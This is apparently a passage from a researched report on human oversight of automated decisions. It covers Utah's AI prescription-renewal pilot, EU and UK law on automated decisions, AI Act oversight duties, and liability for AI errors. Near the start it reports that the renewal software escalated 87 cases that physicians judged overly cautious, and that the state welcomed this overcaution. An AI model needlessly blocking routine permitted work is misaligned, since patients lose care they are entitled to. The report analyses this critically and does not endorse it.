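|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 655 |
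| Software recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Software recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Software escalated, physician agreed that it should | 193 |
| Software escalated, physician found this overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable". Doctronic has also used that figure publicly.

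Second opinions could only raise that number, because a second physician looked at a case only if the first had asked for more information. If second physicians had also read the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, and questioned just 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the software in only 86% of cases. The 91% figure is the better estimate of how often one doctor, checking the software's work, would have let the renewal through, although doctors do differ over such decisions and Fierce Healthcare describes the gap between 91% and 97% as expected disagreement between reviewers. Neither figure would have met the 98% that Utah requires of Legion, although Doctronic covers a much wider range of drugs.

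The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state later began an independent review, for which it relies on ten volunteer clinicians.

The 87 overly cautious escalations are 31% of all escalations. The Office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, then unless the tuning separates the two groups perfectly, some of the new approvals will be cases like the 193 in which the physician wanted more information. A careful gate would therefore require new results after the change. Doctronic also hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Michelle Mello, a health law professor who wrote *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), warns of this kind of "scope creep".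 Once customers have accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it substantially with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

Later figures made the pilot look smaller. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the data Doctronic reported to the state for January to September 2026, and the public radio station KUER published the project's report on October 22. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises the findings. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made, or about a quarter. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern.

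A quarter is far below the 72% in the May results. The two figures could both be right if the 72% leaves out requests that never reached a recommendation, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the patient gave up at the identity check. The published numbers don't show whether it does, and they also leave the denominator for the 13 flags unclear. The flag rate is a little over 2% if physicians reviewed only the renewals the AI completed, and about 0.6% if they reviewed all 2,317 requests.

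Doctronic says there have been no adverse events. In Phase 1, a physician has to approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it, and should stop a dangerous one before it causes injury. The absence of injuries is therefore evidence about the software and the physicians together. The 13 flags are better evidence of what the software might do alone, because it would have issued those renewals.

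Physicians were still reviewing renewals in late June 2026, when the American College of Physicians wrote to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe. By September the pilot had completed nearly 600 renewals, probably for more than 250 patients, although some patients renew several drugs. If the rule requires 250 renewals per drug class, at most two classes could have met it. The October figures don't show whether the state had moved the pilot to Phase 2.

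The original 12 months ended in October. Nonalgorithmic still described the service as open to patients in November, which suggests the state had granted the extension. Utah has also expanded the approach. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October on pilots for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Using outside evaluators from the start would fix one weakness of the Doctronic pilot, provided they check the decisions against patients' full records.

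### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may notice a side effect or see that the drug no longer works. Without that reassessment, the board said, a patient can stay on outdated treatment for years. Its chair, family physician Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that a patient's history or situation has often changed after six months.

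The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care. They also noted that the board is only advisory, and objected that 11 of its 14 members had signed the letter outside a public meeting. They invited the board to review the pilot's data with them, and the two sides have since formed a working group.

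The reply addresses the board's worry about April 2026 but not about Phase 3, because the later phases remove physician review of every renewal. The board's case is also incomplete because the board compares the software with a doctor who reassesses the patient every time, while many ordinary renewals get much less attention.

### Laboratory results the software does not see

Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues make a more specific criticism in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, August 2026): "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Nonalgorithmic reports that they found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can see a patient's laboratory results or doctors' notes.

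Suppose a patient with diabetes has used metformin for years. Her kidneys have weakened since she last saw a doctor, which can make the drug dangerous, but she feels well and truthfully tells the chatbot that she has no new symptoms. Her label matches the dispensing record, and none of the information conflicts, so none of the triggers in the agreement is met. The software includes a question about whether she has had her monitoring tests, but a "yes" doesn't give the results.

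A physician who reviews the case from the same information will probably approve it too. Fierce Healthcare notes that the reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate "based on the information the AI had gathered". The physicians and the AI could therefore agree often and still miss errors that neither could detect. When first physicians disagreed, they wanted more information, and TechTarget gives the example of a confirmatory laboratory result. This suggests that at least some of the reviewers noticed the same gap as Jaiswal and colleagues.

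The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had considered the problem in May in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office conceded that a full health record can reveal failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a drug that a hospital has stopped, while a dispensing record shows only what the pharmacy supplied. It also conceded that the information in a full record matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main field. But it argued that ordinary care often goes ahead without that information. Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and in busy practices a covering clinician may approve a queue of requests with little individual review.

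The Office considered three options: make renewal conditional on either access to the patient's record or a free video appointment, recommend these and record why patients decline, or leave the pilot unchanged. It chose the second because a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Patients who run out of blood pressure tablets because they have no doctor are also at risk, and banning the software would not remove that risk.

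In the memo, the Office expected a strict requirement to add little safety, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal in Phase 1. That reason can't justify the design of later phases, because physicians will stop reviewing every renewal after promotion.

The other reason was that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. The same memo, however, goes on to propose new conditions for several drugs on that list:

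- The Office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, along with similar drugs.
- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, it wanted screening questions about bleeding before every refill, regular physician visits and current laboratory values on file.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90.
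- It wanted to bar automatic renewal of short courses of steroids such as prednisone, and to require regular physician visits for long-term use.

Nonalgorithmic adds the thyroid drug levothyroxine and a heart failure drug to the listed medicines that need blood tests for safe use. These conditions would be a form of the mandatory review described earlier, based on facts the software did not produce. They would also have been easier to write before launch than six months into the agreement.

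The agreement doesn't require a comparison of the software with ordinary practice, which would be a better test of the criticism. Physicians with full records could judge a random set of renewals, some handled by the software and some by doctors' offices, without knowing which were which. If the software missed no more cases of failing kidneys than the doctors' offices did, the memo's argument would be much stronger.

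### Enforcement, remedies and indemnity

The state's main concession is that the licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, so long as the company keeps to the agreement. The promise also protects the clinician named on the prescription from discipline if she serves only as the named prescriber, relies on the software and has no contact with the patient. She takes no professional risk for a decision made in her name, which is the reverse of the moral crumple zone.

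Other clauses shift risk to the company. The agreement does not waive any of a harmed patient's legal remedies, and other state bodies keep their right to act. Doctronic must also indemnify the Office and the division against claims and losses arising from its work under the agreement, so it would have to cover the cost if a patient sued the state over a bad renewal. The indemnity does not directly benefit patients.

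However, the May memo found that Doctronic's own terms of service denied any doctor–patient relationship and said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed three drugs every month at $4 each would pay $72 in six months, so her limit would be $200, well short of the cost of a hospital stay. The Office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and, for renewals, barring the company from using the damages limit or denying a doctor–patient relationship.

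Three months later, Jaiswal and colleagues still describe terms that deny the relationship, cap damages and require patients to arbitrate individually instead of going to court. They also point out that the agreement frees the company from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Without that record, a patient may struggle to show what she told the chatbot, although the agreement requires the system to log each decision for review.

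If a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, she can be identified, her licensing board can discipline her and her insurer can pay. Jaiswal and colleagues count five parties in an automated renewal: the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier cases, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms. Doctronic has bought what it calls a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says it is unclear whether the company bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, and that the courts have not decided, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

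## Who is legally answerable for the decision

Courts have yet to decide who is legally answerable when Utah's software wrongly renews a prescription. In Europe and Britain, data protection law already partly settles the question for many automated decisions, by placing duties on organisations that automate decisions about people. Those duties depend on whether a human took a real part in the decision, so operators have a strong reason to claim that one did.

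### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right against fully automated decisions that change their legal position or affect them in a similarly significant way. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

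The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that sells lenders a score for how likely someone is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

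The CJEU disagreed, holding that calculating the score was already a decision under Article 22 because the score played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Otherwise, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have owed her one and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

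The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this conclusion rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved, so the same score could be a decision when one customer uses it and only information when another does. If an outside company scores benefit claims and a benefits office refuses 97 of every 100 claims with a low score, the company could be making the decisions itself, even though an official signs each letter. The argument would be much weaker if the office refused only 60. The court gave no percentage at which a score becomes a decision. It also did not ask whether the lenders were right to follow the scores, so a very accurate score could count as a decision because people have good reason to rely on it.

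### Uber's two-person fraud team

In SCHUFA, one company calculated the score and another acted on it. Uber did both, and Dutch courts had to decide whether its staff had taken a real part in closing drivers' accounts.

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as drivers who posed as passengers to collect cancellation fees. According to Uber, a specialised team then investigated each signal, and two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation and found "meaningful human intervention" (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*).

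On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had closed three of four drivers' accounts by automated means alone. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened. In the other cases, the court was not satisfied that the risk team's work in Kraków was much more than a "purely symbolic act", a phrase reported in WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023).

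Both courts considered the same two-person rule. The first accepted the rule as evidence of what employees did, while the second looked for evidence of their work in the individual cases. A log showing only two names and two clicks would have helped Uber very little, so an operator that relies on human review should record what the reviewer did, such as "rang the employer, who confirmed a one-off holiday payment".

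The appeal court also took a broad view of which decisions fall under Article 22. In 2021, the District Court had ruled that automatically matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough to qualify. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) reports that the appeal judges treated several processes at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and producing fraud scores.

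In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating drivers, some only temporarily, between 2018 and 2022. Software blocked drivers for suspected fraud or poor customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent block. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that worked on the case, cites a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about the automated decisions. The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%, by the calculation in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed and says people are now involved in these decisions.

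Threshold schemes can impose similar temporary blocks. If the benefits office's software stops someone's payments until a reviewer has looked at the file, the stop may itself be an automated decision, however carefully the reviewer works afterwards. Letting existing payments continue until the review is finished avoids this problem.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The change was still a proposal in August 2026, according to PPC Land.

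### Britain's test for meaningful involvement

Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) reports that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Most significant decisions may now be fully automated if the organisation provides safeguards.

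- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.
- Article 22B keeps tighter limits for sensitive data, such as information about health. An organisation may not fully automate a significant decision that uses such data unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or a law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest.
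- Article 22C sets out the safeguards. People must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

Human "involvement" and human "intervention" refer to different stages. As the law firm Hogan Lovells explains, involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision and determines whether the decision is automated. Intervention is a remedy after an automated decision. A caseworker who reopens a refusal on appeal may correct it, but the original refusal was still automated.

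The UK regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on the new test in March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should review the decision early enough to affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the authority to change it. The reviewer should also be trained to understand the system's logic and limits, and should take account of the data and factors behind the decision. The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria every time and organisations to record how reviewers were involved.

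This guidance is a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May, and in November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The basic position is unlikely to surprise anyone, however. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) shows that the regulator was already warning that decisions could count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not show that their assessment was genuine.

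The ICO has since found this pattern in recruitment. Its *Meaningful human involvement* includes a case study of a tool that rated job applicants red, amber or green. Managers were trained to review every score, but one looked mainly at the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. Most of the employers it spoke to had thought they were using such tools only to support human decisions.

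### Which files in a threshold scheme are automated decisions?

The benefits office can't classify its whole scheme as "automated" or "human". It has to classify each decision separately. Applied to its files, the ICO's draft criteria give these results:

| What happens to the file | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The score is above the threshold and the letter goes out unread | Automated | Nobody took part in the decision |
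| The score is below the threshold, and a reviewer checks the payslips and decides | Human | She could change the outcome before it took effect |
| The score is below the threshold, and a reviewer approves the recommendation at a glance | Automated | She did not assess the case |
| An auditor checks the file after the letter has gone out | Automated | The review came too late |
| The office holds back a random 2% of high-scoring files for a reviewer to decide | Human for those files | The other 98% get no review |

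The ICO does not accept the design of a system as human involvement in its later decisions about individuals, so a manager who sets the threshold at 0.90 does not count as involved in the decisions that follow. The ICO makes an exception for simple rules that involve no evaluation, such as a shop accepting only certain payment cards. A rule that rejects unsigned forms might qualify, but a threshold applied to a model's assessment of someone's income almost certainly would not.

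Suppose an office decides 8,000 of its 10,000 monthly applications automatically and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers. If the reviewers merely approve the system's recommendation in 1,000 of those, then 9,000 decisions are legally automated, which is 90% of the total instead of the 80% the office reports. Those 1,000 applicants will probably get none of the safeguards for automated decisions, because the office believes a person decided their claims.

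The ICO treats both approving and refusing a benefit as having a legal effect, so an office whose software may approve claims but never refuse them, as under California's rule for health insurers, would still be making significant automated decisions. An automatic grant can also be too small. Claims that involve a disability use health data, so in Britain the office would have to show that the law required or authorised the automation and that there was a substantial public interest, or else send every such claim to a person.

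Otherwise, the British rules let the office choose between involving a person properly in each decision and automating it with safeguards. That choice is useful where reviewers do worse than the software. In the office's highest band, reviewers were six times as likely as the software to be wrong, so having them decide every file would satisfy the test for human involvement but increase errors. Article 22 of the EU's rules would let the same office automate those files only if one of three exceptions applied. As a public body, it would normally need a national law, since it has no contract with applicants, and people who can't pay their rent are hardly free to refuse consent. The law firm Travers Smith warns in *UK's data protection reforms take effect* that complying with the British rules does not ensure compliance with the EU's.

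The right to human intervention helps only people who know they have it. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which nearly two in five residents did not know. An operator that relies on this right as a safeguard should explain it in the decision letter and count how many people use it.

Human involvement can also count as meaningful in law and still miss most errors. A trained reviewer with full authority, enough time and access to the file could meet all the ICO's criteria yet catch only 40% of wrong recommendations. The criteria concern how she works, so her office would still have to measure how many errors she catches.

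### What the AI Act requires of providers and operators

The GDPR makes the organisation that decides about a person responsible, whoever built the software. The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between the provider and the organisation using them. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants.

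Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the operator to put in place.

Article 26 requires operators to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the benefits software offers only an "approve" button, the provider has probably breached Article 14. If the software lets reviewers change the result but a manager forbids it, as some managers did in Poland's employment service, the operator is at fault.

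These articles do not generally require a person to review every decision, although two people must confirm a biometric match. A benefits office whose supervisors monitor the software and can stop it might comply with the AI Act, but under the GDPR each refusal would still be an automated decision that needs a legal basis.

Hennis (2026) notes in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that an organisation can also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act, if it rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system. But a contract can't transfer the GDPR's duty to the supplier. A supplier may agree to keep logs and test accuracy, but its paperwork can't show whether anyone in the benefits office looked at a file before the letter went out.

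The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Rules for the listed uses, such as benefits and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. Until then, operators remain subject to Article 22. Even after those dates, the AI Act will mainly let authorities order corrections and impose fines. People who have been harmed will usually have to seek compensation under other laws.

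### Blame falls on the nearest person

Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) explains why the person nearest a faulty system often takes the blame when it fails. Automation spreads control across many people and machines, but the public and the courts still look for one person in control.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was leaking coolant, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 with 228 people on board. After ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. In both cases the people on duty made serious mistakes, but under conditions that others had created.

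Both the distracted safety driver and Uber contributed to the death in the company's 2018 crash in Arizona. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Elish relies on individual case histories, which can't show how often this happens. In civil cases, the employer often pays, because many countries make employers liable for harm their staff cause through negligence at work. The argument applies better to criminal charges, professional discipline and loss of reputation, from which an employer can't fully protect an employee. Doctors are especially exposed, since patients may sue them personally.

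### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had received treatment advice from an AI system. Each participant read one of four scenarios, in which the AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario.

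Participants judged doctors who accepted an AI's recommendation of standard treatment more favourably than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a non-standard recommendation and gave standard treatment gained no similar protection. Participants therefore seemed to consider both what other doctors normally do and what the AI had recommended, and a doctor was safest when the two agreed.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025), participants read about a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. They sided with the patient more often if the AI had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Information about the AI's error rates tended to help the radiologist, presumably because it reminded participants that a radiologist has to dismiss many false alarms.

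Both experiments suggest that overruling software carries a legal risk. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only ten show cancer. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 85 flags and wrongly dismisses five has saved 85 women from unnecessary tests, but has also left five records in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong. A cautious radiologist might therefore recall nearly everyone. Benefits reviewers rarely face lawsuits, but fear of a manager could have the same effect on them.

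Real trials might turn out differently, because the participants read short stories and gave individual opinions, whereas a jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates. Most countries also leave such cases to judges. The results are better evidence of how ordinary people assign blame, and so of what reviewers may fear, than of what courts will decide.

### Britain moves responsibility away from the driver

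The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, rather than the person in the car, responsible for how a self-driving car drives itself on roads in Great Britain. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The government must authorise the car before it may drive itself, and the car must be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver.

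While the car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". If the car runs a red light or speeds, the user-in-charge has not committed an offence. The regulator can instead fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts.

The immunity ends if the car prompts her to take over and she does not do so within the permitted time. Her protection therefore depends on whether that time is realistic, and takeover times in simulators vary widely between drivers. If the permitted time is too short, she becomes a moral crumple zone again.

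An older law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the sensor, the software or the person caused the crash.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it cannot take effect without further regulations. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027 and to allow small pilots of self-driving taxis and buses from spring 2026. For now, the Act is a model for allocating responsibility, with no record of results.

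The rule for self-driving cars would be hard to copy in a benefits office. A log can show whether a car was driving itself, but when a reviewer adjusts a recommendation drafted by software, there is no such clear line between the software's part in the decision and the reviewer's. An equivalent rule could still cover files decided automatically, by making the operator answerable for all of them and protecting reviewers who had no part in them.

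### Claims over defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets some victims claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

An ordinary person may be unable to prove that complex software was defective or that the defect caused her harm. Courts will be able to order the company to disclose evidence. If the claimant still faces excessive technical difficulty, the court can presume a defect or a causal link, provided she shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it. A wrong answer will not always prove a defect, because the test is how safe the public is entitled to expect the product to be. Courts will have to decide how that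 test applies to a scanner that is right 99% of the time.

Human review does not reduce what the provider of defective software owes a patient. If the software misses a tumour and a radiologist misses it too, the patient can still claim in full from the provider, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital.

The directive does little for someone like the cleaner. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. If software wrongly refuses her housing support, her loss is purely financial, so the directive does not cover it. She would have to appeal, complain to a regulator or bring a claim under the GDPR or national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

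Claimants will usually have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and the company responsible. An operator that deletes its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could destroy evidence of whether the software or the reviewer made the mistake.

### Individual reviewers or accountability at the top

Some financial regulators doubt that human review of individual cases is the right way to control AI. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than reviewing each case.

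One reason for this view is that fraud software may have to assess thousands of card payments a minute, and a person who had to approve each one would have no time to check them. British financial law also already has a suitable mechanism. Under the Senior Managers Regime, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, banks must assign responsibility for each main area of business to a named executive. Regulators can take action against her personally if the bank breaks the rules in her area and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike a reviewer, she can change the threshold, hire staff or switch the system off.

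However, an executive oversees decisions in aggregate. If 90 of 8,000 automatic decisions are wrong, she may be able to show that the error rate is low and that she took every reasonable step, but the 90 people affected still need someone who can look at their files. An individual reviewer may also notice a problem that the bank's statistics don't yet show, such as several refusals caused by the same new type of payslip.

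Keeping individual reviewers is worthwhile only if they are free to overrule the software. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the AI Act requires someone who can override the system, but that the systems penalise that person. McClune also argues that proper oversight costs a little at the start and saves much more later, but gives no figures for the saving. The benefits office's calculations suggest that it depends heavily on how many errors reviewers catch.

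A bank could make an executive responsible for the whole system and use reviewers only for disputed or unusual cases. But the ICO counts the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant decision, so the customer can ask for a person to intervene. The bank therefore still needs staff with the time and authority to change the decision.
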